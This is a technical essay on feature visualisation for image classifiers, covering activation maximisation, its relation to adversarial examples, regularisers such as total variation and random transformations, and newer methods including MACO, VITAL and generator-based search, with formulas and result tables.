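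AlexNet is obsolete, but newer networks behave similarly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) samples images that CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, accepts as matches for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and they all look like noise. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximisation to units inside a diffusion model and also got high-frequency noise unless they started from an image that already suggested the feature. Some activations went far above the normal range.

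### The relation to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image, usually a photograph with a tiny alteration, that a network misclassifies because of the alteration. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues makes one in a single step, by adding

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

where $J$ is the network's error on image $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\eta$ is now the whole alteration rather than a step size. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.007, too small to see, this changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph.

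Adversarial attacks and activation maximisation both follow a gradient with respect to the pixels. An attacker starts from a photograph, keeps the change small enough to escape notice, and succeeds once the network mislabels the image. Someone visualising a unit usually starts from noise, puts no limit on how much the image changes, and wants to learn something from the result. The gradient calculation does not depend on the purpose, so activation maximisation that starts from a photograph of a school bus and aims for the "ostrich" output can easily end with an image that still looks like a school bus.

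Plain gradient ascent often fails to produce a recognisable image of, say, an ostrich, because changes too small to see can raise the activation a great deal.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

If that is right, making the invisible changes ineffective should improve the pictures. Adversarial training does this by altering each training image in the most harmful way allowed before the network learns from it. The weights $\theta$ minimise

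$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

where $L_\theta$ is the classification error and $\delta$ is the alteration, whose total size cannot exceed $\varepsilon$.

The two-pixel unit shows why adversarial training should help. Weights of (1, 1) and (11, −9) give the same activation on photographs, but moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ can change the activation by 2$\varepsilon$ with the first weights and by 20$\varepsilon$ with the second. Adversarial training should therefore favour (1, 1), for which gradient ascent brightens both pixels together, as might happen in a photograph.

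Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They used $\varepsilon$ = 3, or about two brightness levels out of 255 per value if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image. Then they ran 200 steps of gradient ascent, with no regulariser, on units in the layer before the class scores.

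On the ordinary network, the results often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. On the adversarially trained network, the results showed recognisable things such as stripes or red limbs, and a given unit produced the same thing whether the search started from noise or a photograph. For two randomly chosen units, the results also matched the test photographs that most activated each unit. The evidence consists of pictures rather than measurements, but the contrast is striking, and many of the examples were chosen at random.

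The training made the classifiers less accurate, especially on the full ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet, in the first two rows, groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.1% | 0.1% |
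| ImageNet | Adversarial | 57.9% | 35.2% |

Adversarial training produces a different network, which is a larger problem for anyone who wants to understand an existing one. The clear pictures show what units in the adversarially trained network respond to, but units in the ordinary network may respond to something else.

The images can also be recognisable without being natural. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used the same approach to generate pictures of ImageNet classes, starting from noise with the average colours and layout of each class. The pictures reached 259 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. They did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones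 and should be low, scoring 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain the discrepancy by saying that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which also raise the confidence of the classifier used to compute the Inception Score.

Later work has mostly used these gradients to generate images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) steers a diffusion model with an adversarially trained classifier and gets better images than an ordinary classifier gives. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a mildly robust classifier, which keeps more of its accuracy. It also cites a conjecture that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the set of natural images, as happens in the two-pixel case.

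A robust network can have recognisable gradients and still categorise images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes a search for realistic images that two robust classifiers confidently assign to different classes. People classified these images consistently, but individual classifiers agreed with them mostly at chance level. These are deliberately hard cases, since at least one classifier had to be wrong about each image the search found. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that a robust network's "dog" unit responds to the same images that people would call dogs.

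### A failed method or an accurate picture

*Feature Visualization* describes the high-frequency patterns as a kind of cheating, since they activate the unit in ways that do not occur in real life. On this view, gradient ascent has failed, and the remedy is to penalise noise or transform the image during the search. Srinivas and Fleuret's result strongly supports this view, because if someone can change the gradients at will without making the classifier perform worse on photographs, an image made from those gradients need not show how it classifies photographs. The checkerboards also support this view.

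The opposing view is that the noise is what the unit responds to, and that people dislike it only because they cannot read it. This view draws on the argument that everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of one family of units in InceptionV1, calls this link causal. Engstrom and colleagues add that a regulariser mixes the researcher's idea of a good picture with what the network has learned, and may suppress features that the network uses.

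Evidence suggests that some of these features are also useful on photographs. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* mentions that one can train a classifier entirely on adversarial examples, or even on crafted noise that an existing classifier labels with high confidence. The noise must therefore carry some information about the classes, although the new classifier may partly be reproducing the old one's quirks. Zhu and Cangelosi cite work showing that networks can generalise well by using high-frequency detail that people do not recognise.

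I think both views are partly right, because the noise mixes patterns that help on photographs with patterns that never occur in them. The causal argument is correct about the synthetic image, but extending it to photographs requires further evidence. In the two-pixel example, with weights of (11, −9), darkening the second pixel raises the activation, but the difference between the pixels does not affect the response to any photograph.

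Blurring away the finest detail in photographs and measuring the unit's activation again might separate the two kinds of pattern, which can't be told apart by looking at the noise. A large drop would suggest that the unit uses detail that people overlook, although the activation might also drop because blurred photographs are slightly unnatural. If the activation hardly changed, the fine noise in the visualisation would probably have little to do with how the unit responds to photographs.

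## Regularisers and image statistics that pull the search towards natural images

Most people who make feature visualisations treat the noise as a fault and try to prevent it. They subtract a penalty from the activation, so that the search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; s(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The regulariser $R(x)$ is large for images that look unnatural in some way, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts against the activation. Gradient ascent then follows both terms:

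$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\bigl(\nabla s(x) - \lambda \nabla R(x)\bigr)$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the search has no penalty and produces noise. A very high $\lambda$ makes the penalty outweigh the activation, so the search produces much the same picture for every unit, usually flat grey.

An ideal $R$ would measure how improbable an image is under $p$. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, argue for restricting the search to natural images because people use networks on such images, and because training leaves a network's behaviour on other images largely unspecified. They concede that the set of natural images is hard to capture in an algorithm, so they use simple substitutes for the ideal $R$, each meant to reduce one visible fault.

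### Penalties on pixels and on differences between neighbours

The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from the average image so that zero is roughly grey:

$$R_{L2}(x) = \sum_i x_i^2$$

The gradient of the squared L2 norm is $2x$, so each step multiplies the whole image by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$ before adding the unit's gradient. Large values shrink by the largest amounts, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture but also lowers its contrast.

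Some limit of this kind is necessary because, in a network without normalisation layers, raising an image's contrast also raises the activations, so the search could keep increasing contrast indefinitely. Mahendran and Vedaldi use a steeper penalty, the sixth power of a pixel's distance from grey, so a pixel at twice the typical distance is penalised 64 times as much as a typical one. They also forbid pixels beyond that distance, but found that the ban alone left many pixels stuck at the limit.

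Neither rule has any effect on noise of moderate strength. Total variation (TV) penalises differences between neighbouring pixels instead:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{u,v} \Bigl( (x_{u+1,v} - x_{u,v})^2 + (x_{u,v+1} - x_{u,v})^2 \Bigr)^{\beta/2}$$

with a further sum over the colour channels. A row of eleven pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 costs 10, while a row with one clean edge from 0 to 1 costs only 1. That holds whether $\beta$ is 1 or 2, but the two settings treat gradual changes differently. Spreading the edge over ten equal steps still costs 1 when $\beta$ is 1, and only 0.1 when $\beta$ is 2. The higher setting therefore turns edges into ramps, and the picture looks blurred.

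The lower setting keeps edges sharp, but when Mahendran and Vedaldi used it to reconstruct a photograph from AlexNet's activations, isolated spikes appeared all over the image. They chose 2 as their default and accepted the blur. Values below 1 describe the brightness changes in real photographs better than either setting but make the spikes worse, so matching one statistic of photographs more closely can make the whole image look less like a photograph.

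### Blurring and clipping

A researcher can also alter the image directly after each step, without writing down a penalty:

$$x \leftarrow r\bigl(x + \eta\,\nabla s(x)\bigr)$$

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* uses this form because it is more general, since the operation $r$ need not correspond to the gradient of any penalty. For example, $r$ can blur the image slightly every few steps.

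The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves are broad changes from light to dark, and the highest-frequency waves alternate from one pixel to the next. Blurring weakens higher-frequency waves more. *Feature Visualization* explains that this is equivalent to an L2 penalty that grows with frequency. Sharp edges also contain high frequencies, so blurring removes edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter preserves edges somewhat better because it averages only neighbours of similar colour.

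After decay and blurring, faint patterns still cover the whole frame, because almost every pixel has some small effect on the activation. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* adds two kinds of clipping to remove them. One sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero. The other does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the activation. It estimates each contribution by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient, because measuring the contributions exactly would mean running the network once for every pixel. Clipping leaves the main object on an empty background, so it favours isolated objects even if the unit responds partly to the surroundings.

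### Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale

A different approach is to require the image to keep activating the unit when it moves a little. The search then maximises an average over random transformations $\tau$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[s(\tau(x))\bigr]$$

Nobody computes the average in full. Each step simply draws a new transformation, applies it to the image and follows the gradient from there.

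The two-pixel unit with weights (11, −9) shows why random shifts work. Suppose a shift swaps the two pixels half of the time. The activation is then $11x_1 - 9x_2$ or $11x_2 - 9x_1$ equally often, which averages to $x_1 + x_2$. The search therefore behaves as if the weights were (1, 1) and brightens both pixels together. The swap makes no difference on photographs, where the two pixels are equal. At least in this simple case, random shifts remove the part of the response that depends on the exact alignment of pixels and keep the part that responds to photographs.

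Shifting the image cancels some of the checkerboard pattern, and it also gave Mahendran and Vedaldi larger, crisper structures for AlexNet's "tree frog" output. *Feature Visualization* uses a longer sequence of transformations for most of its images. At each of 2,560 steps, it pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding.

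These transformations also favour patterns that still activate the unit afterwards. The visualisation would be weaker for a unit that responded only to lines at one exact angle than for one that responded to a wider range of angles, although a five-degree rotation is small.

### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Fine detail may also dominate the gradient because of how the second layer weights the first-layer filters. In a network like AlexNet, the five edge filters tuned to the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90 on photographs, while the five tuned to the highest frequencies averaged 5.4. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* tentatively suggests that the second layer gives the fine filters larger weights to compensate, which would also make the gradient larger for fine detail.

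*Feature Visualization* counters the imbalance by changing the variables of the search. Instead of pixels, it adjusts a list of wave coefficients $z$, and multiplies them by fixed weights $w$ before turning them into an image:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Photographs contain much more energy at low frequencies, so $w$ is large there and small at high frequencies. Under plain gradient ascent the weight counts twice, once in the gradient with respect to $z$ and once when $z$ becomes an image. A wave whose weight is ten times smaller therefore grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. (Adam, the optimiser that the article uses, rescales its steps, so there the factor is closer to ten.)

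Colours need similar treatment, because red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together in photographs. In the article, the search runs over three uncorrelated combinations of the colours, calculated from their correlations in the training set. Each step then changes brightness more readily than it changes one colour alone.

Unlike the penalties, this change of variables keeps every image reachable and leaves the peaks of $s(x)$ where they were. It is a preconditioner, so it changes the route of the search and its speed in each direction. The article leaves open whether it also counts as a regulariser. Activations keep rising as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the search has not converged, but the pictures contain less high-frequency noise even with every other regulariser switched off. In practice, searches stop after a limited number of steps, so making noise slow to grow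 has much the same effect as penalising it. The pictures look better and take shape sooner, though the article warns that a fair comparison is difficult because each variant needs its own settings.

### Starting from a mean image

All these regularisers work on small neighbourhoods or on general image statistics. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that such hand-designed regularisers match only the local statistics of photographs. An image for the "bell pepper" output may contain several scattered pieces of pepper but no complete one. This could mean the network learned only the shiny green skin, or it could simply result from the search, since adding another piece is an easy way to raise the activation.

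Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, try to get one coherent object in two ways. They smooth heavily at first, which gives a single blurry object in the middle, then sharpen it while updating the centre more often than the edges. They also start from an average of real photographs instead of noise.

A neuron that recognises bell peppers has to respond to green ones, red ones, cut ones and piles of them. Starting from noise, different parts of the frame may develop towards different kinds, and the result is an odd mixture of colours and fragments. The researchers therefore make a separate picture for each kind of image, or facet. For a class output, they:

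1. run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer;
2. compress each list to 50 numbers and then to a point on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar photographs close together;
3. divide the points into ten clusters;
4. average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster;
5. run activation maximisation from each average, with total variation and random shifts as regularisers.

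For a neuron in a middle layer, the method uses the 1,000 validation photographs that activate it most, or patches of them. Averaging 15 photographs worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200.

The ten images for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a storefront seen from the car park. The "bow tie" images showed ties on a white background, on one person, on two people and on cats. These are much more informative than one blended image, but much of what they show comes from the photographs used to start the search. An average of 15 storefronts already has the layout and colours of a storefront, and the researchers choose the number of facets in advance. Some "grocery store" images made the network more confident of "custard apple" or "fig" than of "grocery store". The researchers take this as a sign that the method recovers real facets, since many training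 photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit. The same result would also be expected if the search stayed close to its starting image.

### Rewarding differences between images

*Feature Visualization* gets several images without clustering photographs, by optimising them together and rewarding differences between them. For each image $a$, it computes how strongly every pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer responds at the same positions:

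$$G^{(a)}_{ij} = \sum_{u,v} A_i^{(a)}(u,v)\, A_j^{(a)}(u,v)$$

The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between these tables:

$$D = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G^{(a)} \cdot G^{(b)}}{\|G^{(a)}\|\,\|G^{(b)}\|}$$

The search maximises $D$ together with the activations. Because the tables sum over all positions, moving a dog across the frame hardly changes them, but replacing its fur with car paint changes them a lot. $D$ therefore favours images that differ in textures and parts over images that differ in layout.

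With this term, optimisation produced four kinds of curve for a unit that had seemed to show a single curved pattern, and several kinds of ball for a unit in a later layer. However, the term only rewards images for being different, so they do not always fall into the groups a person would choose. Someone might want footballs clearly separated from golf balls and tennis balls, for example. Nguyen and colleagues also note in their survey that nobody knows how different the images should be, or which measure of difference to use. Clustering photographs gives more natural groups, but only for patterns that the dataset contains.

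### MACO: fixing the magnitudes and searching over phases

By 2023 the Fourier method had begun to fail on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that its visualisations of a vision transformer's (ViT) class outputs had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. They had not seen this in older networks such as VGG, and no number of random transformations fixed it. As a preconditioner, the Fourier method only slows the growth of high frequencies, and they suspect that in very deep networks the noise eventually appears anyway.

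Their method, MACO, prevents that growth altogether. Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Writing the magnitudes as $r$ and the phases as $\varphi$, the image is

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(r\,e^{i\varphi}\bigr)$$

MACO works as follows:

1. Compute the magnitudes of many natural images, such as those in ImageNet, and average them at each frequency. This gives $r$, which never changes again.
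2. Start with arbitrary phases and turn them into an image.
3. Crop a random part of the image, about a quarter of it on average, enlarge the crop and add a little random noise.
4. Measure the unit's activation and trace its gradient back to the phases.
5. Adjust the phases to raise the activation, and repeat for 256 steps.

The search has half as many variables as one over the full Fourier coefficients, and no $\lambda$ to tune. The method also averages the pixel gradients over the whole run to find where the image changed most, and makes the other areas transparent.

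The table compares MACO with the method from *Feature Visualization*, using images made for 500 ImageNet classes on each of three networks. The first row gives the distance between the images and photographs of their class, measured in the network's own activations. Lower is better in the first two rows. The last row gives the range of accuracies for six other networks at identifying the class from the images.

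| MACO / Fourier method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class photographs | 1,473 / 1,815 | 1,097 / 1,817 | 1,248 / 1,837 |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | 231 / 250 | 242 / 258 | 313 / 318 |
| Accuracy of other networks | 64–96% / 25–61% | 48–84% / 25–62% | 82–97% / 20–64% |

Other networks recognise the images much more often, which suggests that the images depend less on the quirks of a single network. FID improves only slightly.

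Fel and colleagues also ran a study with 174 people. Participants were shown two copies of a photograph, each with different parts covered, and chose the one they thought activated a class output more. Those who had seen MACO visualisations of the output chose correctly more often than those who had seen visualisations from the Fourier method. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than a group that had seen no visualisations. The transparent areas made no significant difference. The study is better evidence than the table because it tests predictions about a photograph, but it covers only class outputs.

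### Natural magnitudes do not make a natural image

A photograph's magnitudes combined with random phases give a cloudy texture with no objects in it, so fixing the magnitudes does not ensure that the images lie in the space of natural images. Fel and colleagues describe their constraint as a way to ensure this, and Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) repeat the idea when they adopt the method in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. But Fel and colleagues chose to fix the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly from the phases, which the search is free to change.

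The two-pixel unit's activation, $11x_1 - 9x_2$, equals $(x_1 + x_2) + 10(x_1 - x_2)$, where the sum is the low-frequency part and the difference is the high-frequency part. Suppose the pixels now differ by 0.1 in a typical photograph, in either direction. MACO fixes the size of the difference at 0.1 but lets the search choose its sign, and the search always chooses the sign that raises the activation. A real image has many frequencies, and the search can set all their phases to raise the activation at once. If 10,000 waves each contributed +1 or −1, their sum would be 10,000 when all were positive, but typically only about 100 in either direction when their signs were random.

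An experiment on FlexiViT in the MACO paper supports this. The researchers removed the transparency, random crops and added noise, leaving little but the magnitude constraint. The class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the FID worsened from 211 to 325. The Fourier method without its random transformations had an FID of 313, so on this measure the constraint alone did no better than the method it replaces. Most of the improvement seems to come from combining the constraint with crops and noise.

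The constraint also excludes many natural images, because few photographs have exactly the average magnitudes. A photograph of a clear sky, for example, has far less fine detail than one of a gravel path. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) used MACO to change a real photograph so that it activates a unit more, fixing the magnitudes at those of the photograph. The results were slightly noisier and had less contrast than those of the ordinary Fourier method, and the paper concludes that MACO is over-constrained in this setting. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to depart from natural frequencies to reveal a spurious feature that the network uses.

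### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

Magnitudes describe pixels, and two images with the same magnitudes can produce very different activations in a network. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than one that maximises $s(x)$.

For a class output, the references are 50 random photographs of that class. For an inner neuron, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. VITAL passes the references through the network and, for each channel, sorts the activations from all positions by size. Averaging the sorted lists over the references gives a target list $t$. It then sorts the activations $z$ of the generated image in the same way and compares the two lists:

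$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(z_{(i)} - t_{(i)}\bigr)^2$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th value in order of size. The losses from all channels and layers together give the gradient that changes the pixels.

A channel with only four positions might have a target of 9, 2, 1 and 0, because the reference images show one dog's ear. An image full of ears might have activations of 6, 6, 5 and 5, which gives a loss of 16.5. To reduce it, the search has to strengthen one ear and remove the others. Activation maximisation would instead add ears, since more ears raise the mean. This is why VITAL's pictures have less of the repetition that is common in older methods. However, sorting discards the positions, so the loss doesn't constrain where the ear goes relative to the eye, except through what later layers respond to.

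Reference images for an inner neuron often share a background. If a neuron detects the ears of animals that mostly stand on grass, channels that respond to grass will also be active, and matching their activations would put grass in the picture. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the target neuron before matching. They compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, starting from the neuron instead of a class score. The grass channels contribute little to the ear neuron, so their weights are close to zero.

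VITAL normally leaves this step out for class outputs. Including it for "agaric", a type of mushroom, removed the stem and left mainly the cap. The paper describes this as a trade-off, since the picture without a stem is closer to what the network uses but harder to recognise. VITAL also keeps small L2 and total-variation penalties, random shifts and MACO's transparent areas. A class image takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO, and an inner neuron takes two to three minutes.

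### VITAL's results

Görgün and colleagues visualised every ImageNet class three times on five networks. The table shows how often the visualised network assigned the image to the intended class, the FID computed from ResNet-50 features, and how often CLIP picked the right class name.

| Network | Own accuracy, MACO / VITAL | FID, MACO / VITAL | CLIP accuracy, MACO / VITAL / photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
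| ResNet-50 | 29.4% / 99.9% | 361 / 59 | 12.9% / 66.6% / 69.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.2% / 99.9% | 419 / 79 | 9.3% / 58.7% / 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.1% / 99.97% | 370 / 89 | 7.2% / 63.5% / 65.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% / 99.8% | 372 / 128 | 3.9% / 68.2% / 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% / 89.6% | 281 / 174 | 17.5% / 56.0% / 65.8% |

The Fourier method had worse FID and CLIP accuracy than MACO on every network, except for FID on DenseNet-121. DeepInversion, which raises the class score while matching feature statistics, had a better FID than VITAL on ResNet-50 (36), but its CLIP accuracy was only 29.9%. It works only for class outputs and does not work on vision transformers.

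These differences are large, but MACO's scores depend heavily on the settings. In Fel and colleagues' tests, six other networks recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made for ResNetV2. Here, ResNet-50 recognised fewer than a third of the images made for it. The two tests used different versions of the network and different image sizes. Enlarging the images from 224 to 1,024 pixels a side lowered ResNet-50's recognition rate to 2.1%.

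A bigger problem is that most of these measures reward what VITAL does by design, so good scores don't show what drives the class output. FID compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, and VITAL minimises a similar difference. CLIP recognises a VITAL image of a goldfish partly because VITAL used 50 photographs of goldfish to make it. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than it recognised real photographs, which suggests that VITAL's images are unusually typical of their class.

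In another test, the researchers contaminated the references for ResNet-50 with images from outside the class. CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 61.0% with 5 such images, 56.2% with 10 and 47.3% with 20. The researchers present this gradual decline as evidence of robustness. But ResNet-50 still gave the intended label at least 99.8% of the time, so the change in the pictures came entirely from the references.

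For inner neurons, they compared the activations of synthetic images with those of the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most, using 90 neurons of ResNet-50. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random synthetic image activates the neuron more than a random photograph from that set. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.26 for MACO and 0.31 for the Fourier method. VITAL's images activate neurons about as strongly as the best photographs, although the method does not directly optimise for high activation. The other two methods do, yet their images often activate neurons less than those photographs do. On InceptionV1, Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images exceeded photographs tenfold, so whether a method's images exceed the photographs' activations can depend on the network.

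In the first of two user studies, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images of inner neurons matched real patches, and described images in their own words. VITAL received far more ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 than the other methods. Descriptions of its images were also closer to the true class, with a median similarity more than 0.2 higher on a scale where identical meanings score 1. The patch-matching task is close to circular, though, because VITAL optimises its images to match patches of the same kind.

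The second study used the covered-photograph task with 42 people. For class outputs, participants chose correctly 100% of the time with VITAL and with DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method. For nine inner neurons, they chose correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. This is the most useful of VITAL's results because participants had to predict how a unit responds. But the differences are small. If each participant judged one class image per method, VITAL and MACO differ by only three answers for class outputs.

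VITAL still has trouble with complicated scenes. The ambulance and the vacuum cleaner on ResNet-50 are hard to make out, the Persian cat has an unrealistic structure, and on ViT-L-32 the scorpion and the water snake are not clearly visible.

Because VITAL uses the top-activating patches as references, it also has the limits of retrieval. If the dataset lacks a neuron's preferred pattern, VITAL combines the closest matches into a convincing picture of the wrong thing. Relevance weighting removes a background that the neuron ignores, but it cannot add a missing pattern. The top patches may also show only one of several things the neuron responds to, so VITAL first clusters 1,000 patches and makes a picture for each cluster. For one ResNet-50 channel, this produced separate pictures of a burrito and a dog's body, which MACO had merged into a single image.

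### Regularisers in use in 2025

The older regularisers have not disappeared. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, visualises sparse autoencoder features of ResNet-18 by maximising

$$\phi_l(x) - \lambda_{L2}\|x\|_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,TV(x)$$

where $\phi_l(x)$ is the activation of feature $l$. He also pads, shifts, rescales and rotates the image at each step, much as *Feature Visualization* did eight years earlier. For one feature, noise turns into circles and then into objects with the dimpled surface of golf balls. Flovik's network distinguishes only ten classes, so this is an easier case than most.

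MACO is the other common choice. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents it as a way to visualise concepts (directions in a layer's activations). Yamauchi and colleagues use it to explain single predictions in words. They pick the six units that contributed most to a prediction, make one MACO image that activates all six, and find the text descriptions that best match the image.

Their results suggest that the choice of unit can matter more than the choice of regulariser. When they used ordinary neurons of a ViT, the network assigned only 11% of the MACO images to the right class. With SAE features from the same network, the figure was 99%. On ResNet-50, it fell from 92% with neurons to 83% with SAE features. Some of the trouble earlier researchers had with transformers may therefore have come from visualising single neurons.

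### How much of the picture comes from the regulariser

The central objection to all these methods, from Engstrom and colleagues, is that the picture reflects both what the network responds to and what the researcher prefers. Nobody looking at it can tell the two apart. Researchers also tend to keep a regulariser because its pictures are easier to read, which favours legible pictures whether or not the unit responds to anything legible.

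*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* shows how much the image depends on the choice of regularisers. The researchers chose four settings from 300 random combinations of decay, blurring and clipping. For the same "gorilla" output, blurring with very little decay gave broad, smooth shapes, strong decay without blurring brought out fine detail, and clipping half of the pixels left a few isolated regions. The paper sensibly recommends looking at all four styles together, but people usually see only one.

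Defenders of weak regularisers reply that the network determines the content of the image. Total variation, for example, contains no information about gorillas or teapots, and penalises equally smooth images equally. If the same settings produce a dark face for one output and a spout for another, the difference must come from the network.

This answer works well for differences between units, but it does not cover what their pictures have in common, such as smoothness, colour balance and the size of objects. It also does not apply to multifaceted visualisation or VITAL, because both take content from photographs. Even a weak regulariser can change the content by leaving something out. For a unit that responds to fine texture, the search may produce whatever smooth shape activates it next best. Trying several regularisers might not reveal the mistake, since nearly all of them suppress fine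 detail.

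## Searching inside an image generator

Hand-designed regularisers capture only a few properties of photographs, such as smoothness or the balance of frequencies. A trained image generator captures many more, including how the parts of an object fit together. Some researchers therefore leave the pixels alone and search for a good input to a generator. If the generator $G$ turns a code $h$ into an image $G(h)$, they look for

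$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; s(G(h)) - \lambda R(h)$$

The regulariser now applies to the code, and every candidate is an image that the generator can produce. The search finds its direction by combining the pixel gradient with the generator's own derivatives:

$$\nabla_h\, s(G(h)) = J_G(h)^{\top}\, \nabla_x s(x), \qquad x = G(h)$$

Each entry of the table $J_G(h)$ is the rate at which one pixel changes with one number in the code. The pixel gradient is as noisy as before, but the search can reach only images that the generator can produce.

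If a generator always sets both pixels to the same number $h$, the earlier unit with weights (11, −9) has an activation of $11h - 9h = 2h$, the same as a unit with weights (1, 1). The alternating pattern would still activate the unit strongly, but the search can't find it because the generator can't produce it. Real generators are less restricted and can produce some images that look nothing like photographs.

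### DGN-AM

The generator in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reverses part of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. CaffeNet's sixth layer produces 4,096 activations for each photograph, and Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the generator to reconstruct the photograph from them. They penalised differences between the reconstruction and the photograph, both in pixels and in CaffeNet's activations. They also trained a second network to distinguish reconstructions from photographs, and trained the generator to produce reconstructions that this network would classify as photographs. This setup is called a generative adversarial network (GAN).

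The visualisation method, DGN-AM (short for deep generator network activation maximisation), works as follows:

1. Start with a random code.
2. Turn the code into an image with the generator.
3. Run the image through the network under study and measure the unit's activation.
4. Trace the gradient back through that network to the pixels, and from there through the generator to the code.
5. Change the code to raise the activation, clip each number to a normal range, and repeat.

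The weights of both networks stay fixed. The objective is $s(G(h)) - 0.005\,\|h\|$, so the penalty on large codes is slight. The clipping keeps each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations, measured on validation photographs, and it improved the images substantially. The generator learned only from codes that photographs produce, so it may not produce a sensible image from a very different code.

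The researchers tried random combinations of penalty, step size and number of steps, and kept the ones that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was. Choosing settings by eye therefore favours natural-looking images, which are not necessarily more faithful to what the neuron responds to.

The result also depends on which layer the generator reverses. Generators that reverse CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those that reverse its fully connected layers produced whole objects. The researchers suggest that each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area of the image, so the search has to adjust every area separately and nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four.

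With the sixth-layer generator, many class outputs produced a single complete object in realistic colours, such as a table lamp, whereas earlier methods produced scattered pieces. This suggests that classifiers learn whole objects, unless the generator supplied the structure.

### Does the structure come from the generator?

To find out, the researchers trained three more networks, each with 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the rest contained altered copies. For one network they cut each photograph into quarters and rejoined them in random order, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They then visualised the class outputs with the same generator as before. The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details, respectively.

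So the generator can produce unnatural images when they raise the activation. But this is a favourable test, because these networks had to tell a cut-up bird from an intact one, so the arrangement of the parts must have strongly affected the class scores. In an ordinary classifier, a unit's activation may not depend on how the parts are arranged. The gradient then doesn't steer the arrangement, and the image shows whichever one the generator tends to produce.

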